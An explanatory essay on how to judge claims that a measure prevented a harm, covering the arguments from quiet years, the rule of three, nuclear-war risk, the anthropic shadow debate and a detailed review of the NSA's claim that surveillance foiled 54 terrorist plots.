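# Foiled plots and wars that never happened as evidence that a measure works

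## What does it mean to say that a measure prevented something?

Governments, armies and companies often defend a measure by pointing to a harm that did not occur while the measure was in place. Police chiefs count the terrorist plots that ended in arrests, and defenders of nuclear weapons point to the absence of a third world war since 1945. Such claims help justify large budgets and wide powers, but they are unusually hard to check because they concern non-events, meaning harms that somebody feared or planned but that did not occur.

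An old joke illustrates most of the difficulty. A man scatters powder on the ground to keep elephants away. When a passer-by objects that there are no elephants for thousands of miles, the man takes this as proof that the powder works. Wilson (2013), in *Ward Wilson Wednesdays Part 4*, a critique of nuclear deterrence, tells a version in which a New Yorker whirls a dead pink squirrel over his head. Wilson calls it a deterrence joke because people usually prove deterrence the same way. They make a threat, the other side does nothing, and they claim success.

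A man who uses powder to repel elephants in New York can't show that it works by pointing to the absence of elephants, because there would be none even if the powder did nothing. He would need to know what would have happened without the measure, called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe that, so the usual substitute is a baseline rate, which is how often the harm would occur without the measure. The baseline rate for elephants in New York is known to be zero, but nobody knows the rate for terrorist attacks or wars between great powers.

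Suppose burglars break into one house in fifty on a street each year. A family that installs an alarm and then has a quiet year has learned almost nothing about whether the alarm works, since a house without one had a 98% chance of the same result. If burglars broke into nine houses in ten, the same quiet year would be much stronger evidence that the alarm worked.

### Four explanations for one absence

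When a feared harm doesn't happen, the measure may have worked, something else may have stopped the harm, the threat may never have been serious, or people may have been lucky. More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a good detective may uncover a weak plot that also had a faulty detonator. The absence of harm is consistent with all four explanations, so distinguishing them requires looking for the other evidence we would expect if each were true.

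If the measure worked, the harm should be more common in places that lack it and should return when it lapses. Any attempt made despite the measure should have failed at the point where the measure operates. If a burglar sets off an alarm, runs, and robs the unprotected house next door, that is good evidence that the alarm worked. A measure that works by discouraging people from trying is harder to assess, because there is no attempt to examine. Wilson points out that deterrence happens in someone's mind, and that a leader who backs down has every reason to deny afterwards that the threat influenced the decision.

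If something other than the measure prevented the attack or war, there should still be evidence of a real attempt, or of a real decision to hold back, but that evidence will point to another cause, such as a neighbour's phone call or a quarrel among the plotters. Comparable places without the measure should have about as few attacks or wars. An agency can easily overlook this possibility in good faith, because it knows its own part in a case much better than anyone else's.

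A threat that was never serious should leave little evidence beyond perhaps some talk, with no materials and nobody capable of using them. The harm should also be absent from places with no protection. Political scientists face the same issue when they study why wars and revolutions happen and need "negative" cases, in which none occurred, for comparison. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) propose that researchers include only negative cases in which the outcome was possible and set the others aside as uninformative. That rule excludes the absence of elephants in New York. A half-formed bomb plot is much harder to classify, because people usually disagree about whether the plotters could have built a bomb.

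Luck produces near misses, in which a real attempt gets past the measure and fails for a reason nobody arranged, such as a damp fuse. If luck is the explanation, the harm should also occur sooner or later with the measure still in place, and a long quiet period may give no warning. Wilson gives the example of Hurricane Sandy, where a century without a storm of that force and size did not prove that one could never come. Defenders of a measure often cite near misses, fairly, as proof that the danger is real, but the measure also failed in each near miss of this kind.

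### What the measure did in the case

Even when everyone agrees that a threat was real and that a measure played a role, public argument tends to confuse four claims. The first is that the authorities used the measure in the case. The second is that the measure contributed to the outcome, which might have been the same without it. The third is that the measure was necessary, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. The fourth is that the measure's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

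In an invented example, three men plan to bomb a railway station. In March a shopkeeper rings the police about a customer who wants a suspicious quantity of chemicals, and the police send an informant to befriend him. In May an analyst runs the customer's telephone number through a database of everybody's call records and finds frequent calls to a second man. Two days later the informant, who has never heard of the database, reports the names of both accomplices. In June the police arrest all three men, with the bomb half built.

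A minister can truthfully say that investigators used the database in a case that ended with a foiled bombing. The minister can probably also say that it contributed, since the police had one name two days sooner and could start watching that man over the weekend. But the database was not necessary, because without it the informant would still have delivered both names, the police would still have made the arrests in June, and the station would still be standing. Suppose instead that the informant never learns of the man whom the analyst found, and that he is the one who can finish the bomb after his friends go to prison. The database would then be necessary, but the minister could issue the same press statement in both cases.

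Necessity is a harsh test in one respect. If the database and the informant would each have been enough alone, then neither was necessary, even though the station would have been lost if both had been missing. Engineers build overlapping safeguards so that no single one has to hold, and a backup that made no difference in ninety-nine cases may be worth having for the hundredth. This is a reasonable argument that a measure is worth having, but it requires an estimate of how often the other safeguards fail, which a list of cases in which somebody used the measure does not provide.

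Whether a measure is worth having depends on more than its successes. An assessment of the database must also count the times it led officers to pursue innocent people, the loss of privacy for everyone in it, and what else the same staff could have done with their time. A measure can therefore be necessary in one case and still not be worth having overall. Whether a measure prevented harm also depends on which harm is meant. The arrests in June prevent this bomb, but not every bomb if friends of the three men take over the plan.

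### Too much credit and too little

Officials have strong reasons to claim more than the facts support. Security files are secret, so the people who make a claim are often the only ones who can check it. When American officials credited surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, with a part in stopping 54 terrorist plots, newspaper readers could not tell in which cases the surveillance was necessary and in which it merely appeared in the file. An official also gains little by ending a useless programme, but will have to answer for ending one shortly before an attack, whether or not it would have helped. If nobody recorded a measure's purpose beforehand, its defenders can choose one afterwards. Wilson compares them to a witch doctor who, after his patient dies, tells the angry relatives that the potion prevented a great deal of pain.

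Yet prevention that works may get no credit. Taleb, in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*, imagines a legislator who pushes through a law that takes effect on September 10, 2001 and requires a locked, bulletproof cockpit door on every airliner. The doors are expensive for the struggling airlines, and flight crews dislike them. The attacks of September 11 never take place. The public sees a costly rule against something that has not happened and may well vote the legislator out, and he dies believing he did nothing useful.

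The story is persuasive partly because Taleb made it up and can stipulate that the doors would certainly have prevented the attacks. Nobody in the story knows this. To the legislator's voters, the law looks exactly like an expensive precaution against a danger that never existed, and the sponsor of such a precaution would deserve to lose. Taleb also grants, a few pages earlier, that with locked doors "something else might have taken place", though he does not know what. The doors are therefore necessary to stopping the attack that history records, but it is unclear whether they would have kept the same people from mounting a different one.

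The legislator is a victim of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes a threat look exaggerated. People often cite the year 2000 computer problem, where years of repairs preceded a quiet New Year. The paradox is a good reason not to hold a quiet outcome against a measure, but it doesn't make the outcome evidence for the measure. A threat that really was exaggerated looks exaggerated too, so the man with the powder could appeal to the paradox as readily as the legislator.

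Election results offer some evidence of how little credit voters give for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US federal spending on disaster relief with spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They tested whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more money in the preceding three years, using data from 3,141 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their model in effect compared each county with itself over time, after removing effects common to the whole country in each election. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. Healy and Malhotra estimated that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

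Preparedness spending did reduce damage. A 1% increase in spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.1% less disaster damage in the next. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and spending $670 million over two cycles, so each dollar saved about $7 within a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimate a total saving of about $15 when they include later years and allow for interest and depreciation. This is an average, and they expect an additional dollar to save somewhat less, since governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

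Healy and Malhotra also had to deal with a rival explanation of the kind described above. Preparedness money tends to go to places that disasters have recently hit, and damage there usually falls afterwards whatever anyone does. When they allowed for earlier damage and relief spending, the estimated effect of preparedness shrank by about a fifth. No one could have shown this with data from a single county, let alone from one voter's experience. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

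Healy and Malhotra raise the possibility that voters do not reward prevention, despite its usefulness, because they cannot see what would have happened without it. A farmer who receives a cheque for ruined crops knows what it is worth, but nobody can observe the damage that a flood would have done without the levee. However, voters in their study rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, with no detectable reward for visible collective relief such as debris removal. Part of the gap between how voters reward relief and prevention may therefore reflect who gets the money. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward spending on prevention that went directly to them.

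Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. The respondents also rated imaginary governors who had or had not raised spending on prevention or relief, with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere to pay for it. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. People may not vote the way they answer surveys, but Gilens and colleagues also found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums, on any subject, over a similar period.

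They suggest that voters lack information about prevention because, unlike relief, it usually doesn't follow a newsworthy disaster. That would reconcile the two studies, since Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what each governor had spent, which hardly anybody tells voters in a real election. But neither study tests the preparedness paradox directly, because both measure support for spending rather than what people conclude about a threat after it fails to arrive.

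If voters undervalue prevention because they lack information, they should reward prevention they can see, and there are some signs that they do. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% higher in those counties than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other differences between the places. They describe airport security after September 11, which is even more visible, as an exception to the neglect of preparedness, and suspect that it may have received too much attention. A politician who follows these incentives will put visible measures such as airport security ahead of less visible ones such as levees, even when the less visible ones would prevent more harm.

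## How much can years without an attack or a war prove?

A year without a burglary is better evidence that an alarm works on a street with many burglaries than on a safe one. Suppose harms happen at random, at an average rate of r per year. If we divide the year into n short slices, each has a chance of about r/n of containing a harm. The chance that none of them does is about (1 − r/n)^n, which approaches e^(−r) as the slices get shorter, where e is about 2.718. The chance of t years in a row without harm is therefore e^(−rt). A house that averages one burglary a year without an alarm has a 37% chance of going a year without one even if its new alarm does nothing. For a house that averages one burglary every fifty years, the chance is 98%.

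The likelihood ratio for a measure is the chance of the quiet years if the measure works, divided by their chance if it does nothing. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, multiplies the odds one gave beforehand by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 20 turns even odds into 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

If the rate is r without the measure and s with it, the ratio after t quiet years is e^((r−s)t). The exponent is the average number of harms a working measure would have prevented in that time. The ratio reaches 20 when the exponent is about three, because e^3 is about 20.

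In a simple example, a type of attack would hit a country once in 50 years, and a measure halves that rate if it works. The chance of ten years without an attack is 90% if the measure works and 82% if it doesn't, a ratio of about 1.1. After those ten years, someone who began with even odds should put the chance that it works at about 52.5%. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 300 years without an attack, and even for a measure that stopped every attack it would take about 150. Evidence against the halving measure would be almost as hard to get. A single attack is half as probable if the measure works, so it would halve the odds, cancelling about 69 years without one.

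Now suppose that a country suffers an average of four attacks a year and adopts a measure that halves them if it works. A working measure would prevent two attacks in an average year, so one quiet year gives a ratio of e^2, about 7.4, and raises a 50% probability that the measure works to 88%. Eighteen quiet months would give a ratio of about 20. This measure is no more effective than the one against the rarer attack, but evidence that it works accumulates faster because the baseline rate is 200 times as high.

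The figure of four attacks a year has to be right, though. If officials took it from one unusually bad year that prompted them to act, the next year would probably have been quieter anyway. The attacks also have to be independent of one another. Suppose terrorists attack in campaigns, with sixteen attacks in one year out of every four and none in the other three. The average is still four a year, but three years in four are quiet with or without the measure. Halving the number of attacks in each campaign makes a quiet year hardly any more likely, and the ratio falls from 7.4 to almost exactly 1.

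Sometimes no number of quiet years can show whether a measure works. Imagine that a railway's head of security believes terrorists would attack it at a rate of 0.2 a year without passenger screening, and that screening prevents 95% of the attacks. A critic believes that screening does nothing and that the rate is 0.01 a year with or without it. Both expect 0.01 attacks a year while the screening continues, so they give any number of quiet years the same probability, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many years pass. If the railway stopped screening, the head of security would expect an attack about every five years, while the critic would expect no change. As with the elephant powder, settling the disagreement requires outside evidence, such as the record of similar railways that don't screen anybody.

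There is no such comparison for nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that since 1945 there have been only a handful of crises in which the use of nuclear weapons was even remotely plausible. Forecasters therefore lack the data they normally use to check their accuracy. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, reviews published estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war and finds that they differ widely.

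### The rule of three

Even without a baseline, years without an attack or a war can rule out very high rates of harm while the measure is in place. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, gives a shortcut called the rule of three. After n trials without a harm, one can be 95% confident that the chance of harm in each trial is at most about 3/n.

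Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain where the rule comes from. If the chance of harm in each trial is p, the chance of n harmless trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. If p were any higher, at least one harm would occur more than 95% of the time. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound was 4 in 1,000 operations for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest, so some of the surgeons were more confident than their results justified.

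About 81 years have passed since 1945 without a nuclear war. Treating each year as a trial, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. That is a weak result, since a danger of 3.7% a year would mean a nuclear war every 27 years on average. Much lower rates fit the record too:

| Annual rate of nuclear war | Average wait | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 27 years | 5% |
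| 1% | 100 years | 44% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 92% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | almost 100% |

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on the chance that nuclear deterrence will fail, Hellman estimates the risk at roughly 1% a year. At that rate, a nuclear war is more likely than not within the 85-year life of a child born today. He would consider a risk of 1 in 100 million a year acceptable, which is comparable to the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. The two rates differ by a factor of a million, but 81 years without nuclear war are only about 2.2 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

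These figures also describe the world as it has been, with its nuclear weapons, treaties, alliances and luck. They do not show how often great powers would have fought without nuclear weapons. Defenders of deterrence need to know that, and researchers try to establish it with statistical tests of the post-1945 peace. Since there could be no nuclear war without nuclear weapons, the 3.7% is better understood as a limit on one of deterrence's risks than as a measure of its benefits.

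People can easily mistake the upper bound for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) illustrate the problem in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Neither this bound nor the observed frequency of zero is a sensible basis for choosing between the two agents.

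Winkler and colleagues start instead from a prior, a description of what somebody believed before seeing the data. A doctor might have expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and been 95% sure that it was less than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, that doctor should put the risk at about 0.02%. But the result depends heavily on the prior. When Winkler and colleagues tried a range of supposedly neutral priors on the same 167 patients, the upper bound on the risk varied from almost zero to 1.8%. A defender and a critic of nuclear deterrence can likewise look at the same 81 years and reasonably keep most of their original opinions.

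Assuming the worst is not always cautious, either. Winkler and colleagues describe a programme that screened newborns for rare disorders, in which a baby girl tested positive after about 13,000 tests with no false positives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while their best estimate was 5.3%. Similarly, if an agency sets its baseline rate at the upper bound from a quiet period before its programme began, it will credit the programme with preventing harms that might never have happened. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.

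### Are the years alike?

The rule of three assumes that every year carries the same risk and that one year's outcome does not affect another's, and neither is true of nuclear war. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 probably held more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years from 1955, though it made up 0.13% of the time. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes a state as going to nuclear war when its inclination to attack crosses a threshold. Both the inclination and the threshold shift with leaders, policies, weapons and international tension, so the probability differs between states and changes over time.

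If the rate varies from year to year, the chance of t quiet years is still e^(−rt), where r is the average rate over the period. The 3.7% is therefore an upper bound on the average danger since 1945, but the danger next year could be far higher if a crisis breaks out.

Counting years may be the wrong approach if most of the risk comes from crises. Suppose there have been five grave crises, none of which led to war. The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the chance of war per crisis. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Five independent crises, each with a one-in-three chance of war, would all end peacefully about 13% of the time, which is only somewhat unusual. Studying how each crisis unfolded may reveal more than counting crises, which is why Hellman draws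 on near misses.

The argument that nuclear war is mathematically inevitable also assumes a constant rate. For any fixed r above zero, the chance of avoiding war, e^(−rt), shrinks towards zero as t grows, so war must come eventually. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* notes that some people have used this argument to call for unilateral nuclear disarmament, and objects that one-sided steps could embolden aggressors. The argument also has a mathematical gap, because r need not stay constant. If the danger were 1% a year now and halved every decade, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 13%.

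### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

A quiet record may also mislead because people can look back on a century only if somebody survived it. A catastrophe that killed everybody could not appear in anybody's history, however common such catastrophes were. This is an extreme selection effect, a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be seen or counted. It doesn't arise for terrorist attacks, which leave survivors, and would arise for nuclear war only to the extent that such a war might leave nobody alive.

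*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate the risk of disasters that could have wiped them out, because only survivors can study the past. In its example, a volcanic supereruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 2,000 planets with these odds, about 1,000 would have an eruption, and people would survive on about 100 of those. Of the 1,100 planets that still had people, only one in eleven would have an eruption in its past. Survivors who estimated the risk from that record would put it at one in eleven, when the true chance was one in two, or 5.5 times as high.

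The deadlier the eruptions, the greater the discrepancy. If nobody ever survived one, every surviving population would find no eruptions in its past, whatever the true rate. For such events, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They use this to attack a well-known argument by the physicists Hut and Rees that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays with far more energy than any accelerator can produce have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if cosmic rays had destroyed either one, nobody would have been here to observe it.

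The calculation about the planets is correct, but it starts from a known eruption rate and works out what survivors will find. Anyone estimating the danger has to do the reverse and infer an unknown rate from what survivors find. The philosopher Teruji Thomas makes this objection in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), and argues that survival itself must be counted as evidence, because populations are much more likely to survive for a long time where eruptions are rare.

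Suppose a planet's inhabitants look back over eleven periods of a million years and find one eruption, which they had a 10% chance of surviving. They compare two possible rates, one eruption in eleven periods and one in two. A population has a 39% chance of surviving all eleven periods at the lower rate and a 0.14% chance at the higher rate, so survival favours the lower rate by a ratio of about 281. Among populations that survive, exactly one eruption is more likely at the higher rate, with a chance of 39% against 10%. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe, and it favours the higher rate by a ratio of about 3.9. Together, these two facts favour the lower rate by a ratio of 281 divided by 3.9, or about 72.

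That is the same ratio they would have reached if eruptions were harmless. Given how many eruptions occurred and how deadly they are, the chance of surviving them is the same whatever the underlying rate, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Thomas illustrates this with a man who tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. His dog sometimes barks at heads, but happens not to bark during these tosses. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

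By the same argument, a long history without an eruption that would have killed everyone is evidence that such eruptions are rare, just as a thousand tails in a row are evidence that a coin seldom lands heads. One objection is that survivors could not have observed any other history. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth and would have been there to see its destruction. The Martian can treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. An Earthling has the same information about the Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why the Earthling should draw a different conclusion from it.

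Selection by survival is a problem when someone chooses cases by their outcome. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has died of a heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had picked ten people at random in their youth and all had reached 100, that would have been good evidence. Thomas argues that the Earth's inhabitants are not in the position of the researcher who looks only for centenarians.

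The reply rests on a disputed principle. Thomas holds that people who know who they are should match their confidence in an event to its known chance. On a rival view, this rule applies to somebody who does not yet know which person in the world they are. The two views conflict when an event affects how many people ever live. For somebody who does not yet know who they are, being Jacob is ten times as likely in a world of 10 people as in a world of 100, so learning "I am Jacob" favours the smaller world. Since fatal eruptions lead to smaller populations, the rival view could raise the estimated danger. Thomas finds it implausible that ordinary reasoning about a coin should depend on how many people exist as a result of the toss, but expects this step to be controversial. Even if the rival view is right, it does not support the original argument, because it would affect the Martian as much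 as the Earthling, although only the Earthling's existence depended on there being no fatal eruption.

Who is right makes a large difference over long periods. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied the quiet-years formula to the 200,000 years or more that humans have existed. They found that surviving that long is a million times more likely if the natural extinction rate is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 1 in 14,000. They then asked how much selection by survival might weaken this result. When they assumed that the ability to study the past arises by chance at a constant rate, their upper bounds on the extinction rate less than doubled. They reasoned that if extinction rates were high, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so quickly, and would look back on a short history.

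The bias became severe only if science had to take nearly 200,000 years to develop, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible. Thomas thinks no correction is needed even then, because humanity still survived those years, even if science could not have developed sooner.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their result offers no similar reassurance about nuclear weapons or other dangers that early humans did not face. The dispute over the anthropic shadow matters much less for nuclear war. If Thomas is right, 81 years without a nuclear war favour an annual risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 1% by a ratio of 2.2, as before. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, and a nuclear war would leave no survivors, the ratio is 1, which means those years favour neither estimate.

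## Did NSA surveillance stop 54 terrorist plots?

No public evidence supports the claim that NSA surveillance stopped 54 terrorist plots. The number comes from a list of cases in which American intelligence agencies believed surveillance had helped, and some of those cases involved no plot. Outsiders with access to the secret files later checked part of the list case by case, which is rare for claims of prevention.

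### How "contributed to" became "thwarted"

On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published the first story based on documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. It revealed that the agency collected Americans' telephone records in bulk, gathering everyone's first and searching them for suspects later. On June 18 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told the House Intelligence Committee that this and a second programme had supplied "critical leads to help prevent over 50 potential terrorist events". He did not explain what counted as an event. In a speech the following week he put the number at 54. He said the programmes had "contributed to our understanding" in these cases and had helped to disrupt plots in many of them.

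Read strictly, Alexander claimed only that surveillance had contributed to stopping the plots, and he left open whether they would have failed anyway. Others soon repeated the number without these qualifications. *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013), by the news organisation ProPublica, tracks how the claim spread. President Obama said in Berlin that the information had averted at least 50 threats, "so lives have been saved". Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, told the House in July that the two programmes had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times. Another congressman, Joe Heck, gave all the credit to the law behind the phone records programme and said that all 54 plots had targeted the United States. He was criticising an amendment, narrowly defeated in the House, that would have stopped the collection of Americans'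 phone records. One television host raised the number to 56.

The NSA was partly responsible for the claim that it had foiled 54 plots. According to ProPublica's *How the NSA’s Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread*, Alexander was fairly consistent in his own speeches. He spoke of "54 different terrorist-related activities", of which 42 were plots and 12 were cases of material support, which means giving money or other help to a terrorist group. But one of his slides at a security conference in Las Vegas in July read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED". A two-page handout of declassified NSA examples was titled "54 Attacks in 20 Countries Thwarted By NSA Collection". It listed 13 plots in the United States, 25 in Europe, 11 in Asia and 5 in Africa. Those figures add up to 54, so the handout counted the 12 material-support cases as plots. When ProPublica asked about one congressman's reference to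 54 foiled plots, his spokeswoman replied that he was citing declassified information directly from the NSA.

Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, had read the full classified list. At a hearing on October 2, 2013, he asked Alexander whether he agreed that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States, and Alexander said yes. According to The Washington Times (2013), Alexander also acknowledged that the phone records database had helped foil only one or perhaps two of those 13. In July, Heck had credited the same programme with 54.

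### Two programmes behind one number

The phone records programme operated under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), testimony to Congress by the chairman of a government privacy board, describes how the programme worked. Certain telephone companies had to give the NSA nearly all their call records every day. A record contained the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not the conversation itself. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to terrorism. The search then returned every number in contact with the first one, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with those in turn. The NSA called these steps "hops". If every phone had contact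 with 100 others and none of them overlapped, a three-hop search would reach about a million phones.

The second programme operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. The NSA uses it to intercept the content of calls and emails of particular foreigners outside the United States, including their communications with Americans. Alexander said that Section 702 had provided the initial tip in roughly half of the 54 cases. The evidence that Section 702 works is stronger than the evidence for the phone records programme. In *Connecting the Dots*, a Hoover Institution study, Erwin (2014) had little doubt that Section 702 was effective but found the bulk phone records to be of marginal value.

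Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the phone records collected under Section 215. (These are not the same 12 as the material-support cases, since they include a plot to bomb the New York subway.) Much of the controversy in 2013 was about the phone records, because they covered almost everybody in the country. Anyone who used the single figure of 54 to defend both programmes was crediting the phone records with the successes of the email intercepts.

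### Checking the twelve cases

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which Medine chaired, is an independent agency that Congress created on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. It weighs counterterrorism measures against privacy and civil liberties. After Snowden's leaks, members of Congress and President Obama asked it to examine the NSA's programmes. The board's members received classified briefings and files on all 12 cases and questioned the agencies about them. They also showed the agencies a draft of their account so that officials could correct mistakes and point out omissions. The board published its report in January 2014.

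The board first considered what bulk collection could do that other methods could not. The FBI could already obtain a suspect's phone records with a subpoena or a national security letter, a demand for records that does not need a judge's approval. But a request might take days, and investigators had to send a separate one to each company. The companies had to keep records for only 18 months and would normally supply only records of the suspect's direct contacts. The NSA's analysts could search five years of records from several companies almost instantly and see the contacts of the suspect's contacts.

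That last ability might reveal links that nobody would otherwise look for. Suppose suspect A often calls B, about whom the NSA knows nothing, and B often calls C, a known terrorist. Investigators who have only A's records may see no reason to ask for B's, and so never learn that B connects A to C.

These advantages were real, so the board looked for a case in which any of them had mattered. It asked whether less intrusive methods could have achieved comparable results, and whether any value unique to the programme outweighed the damage to privacy and civil liberties. To make the comparison, it sorted the agencies' examples into seven kinds of success. Some of the 12 cases belong to more than one kind, so the counts add up to more than 12.

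| Kind of success | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no contacts in the United States ("negative reporting") | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping investigators set priorities in an urgent case ("triaging") | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown terrorism suspect | 1 |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
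| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

A thwarted attack would belong in the last row, where the board found no cases. It found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records "made a concrete difference in the outcome" of an investigation. In nearly all of the seven cases in the second row, the NSA's information only matched what the FBI had found independently. In the four urgent cases, the NSA passed on phone numbers quickly, but the numbers did not help disrupt an attack.

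This is strong evidence, because the agencies had put the 12 cases forward as successes, and their list should have included any attack that the programme had been necessary to stop. The list could still miss contributions that nobody noticed at the time. The board conceded that intelligence work is cumulative, and that investigators can rarely point to one technique without which a plot would have succeeded. So it looked for any concrete result, decisive or not, that investigators could not have obtained by requesting the records of particular suspects, and found little evidence of one.

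### The cases that officials made public

Officials publicly discussed four of the 54 cases in some detail, and all four were among the 12 that the board examined. The best known is the plot to bomb the New York subway. On September 6 and 7, 2009, the NSA intercepted emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan from somebody in the United States who wanted advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and began watching his home around the clock. Early on September 9 he left for New York by car, and agents followed him. By the government's account, the FBI gave his phone number to the NSA only that night. A search of the database then turned up a phone belonging to Adis Medunjanin, one of his accomplices in New York.

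Erwin argues from court records and press reports that the FBI had already connected the two men by that time. Travel records showed them on the same flight out of Newark in August 2008, on their way to train in Pakistan, and an informant had probably linked them too. The board also found that the FBI knew about Medunjanin from other sources. Agents did not arrest him until January 2010, so any time the database saved made no apparent difference. Even the handout about 54 thwarted attacks states that the FBI was already aware of him.

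The plot collapsed partly by accident. Investigators in New York showed photographs of Zazi to an imam, who told Zazi about their questions. Zazi flew back to Colorado on September 12, and the FBI arrested him a week after that. He later said that he and his friends had abandoned the plan because they knew the government was watching them.

The evidence that the intercepted emails were necessary is much stronger than the evidence for the phone records, because the emails started the investigation. But the NSA may not have needed its new legal powers to read them. An Associated Press examination of the case found that the FBI had authority to monitor email accounts linked to terrorists before Congress passed the surveillance laws of 2007 and 2008, and regularly did so.

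In the second case, the NSA was monitoring an extremist in Yemen under Section 702 and noticed a contact in Kansas City. The FBI identified the contact as Khalid Ouazzani, and through him found other people in the United States who had discussed bombing the New York Stock Exchange. The NSA searched its phone records only after that, and the numbers it found duplicated information the FBI already had.

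It is also doubtful how serious this plot was. The board describes it as being in its very early stages and says that all those involved were eventually convicted for their roles in it. But *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* notes that prosecutors never charged anyone with planning an attack on the exchange. Ouazzani pleaded guilty to bank fraud, money laundering and conspiracy to support al-Qaeda. According to the *Kansas City Star*, one of the men had compiled a short report on the exchange from maps, tourist brochures and similar material, and his contact in Yemen tore it up and threw it in the street. Court records suggest that the men in Yemen who received more than $20,000 from Ouazzani may have been swindling him. Surveillance did lead to people who were sending money to men they believed were al-Qaeda, which has some value, but calling this a thwarted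 attack assumes that they would have gone on to attempt one.

The third case concerns David Coleman Headley, a Chicago man who had helped to plan the 2008 attack on Mumbai. The FBI arrested him in October 2009, when he was involved in a plot against a Danish newspaper that had published cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. ProPublica's investigation concluded that a tip from British intelligence led the authorities to him. The board found that officials had identified him without using Section 215, and that the phone records again only confirmed what the FBI knew. Headley's case also shows the limits of a list of successes, which counts the planned attack on the newspaper but leaves out the Mumbai attack because it was carried out.

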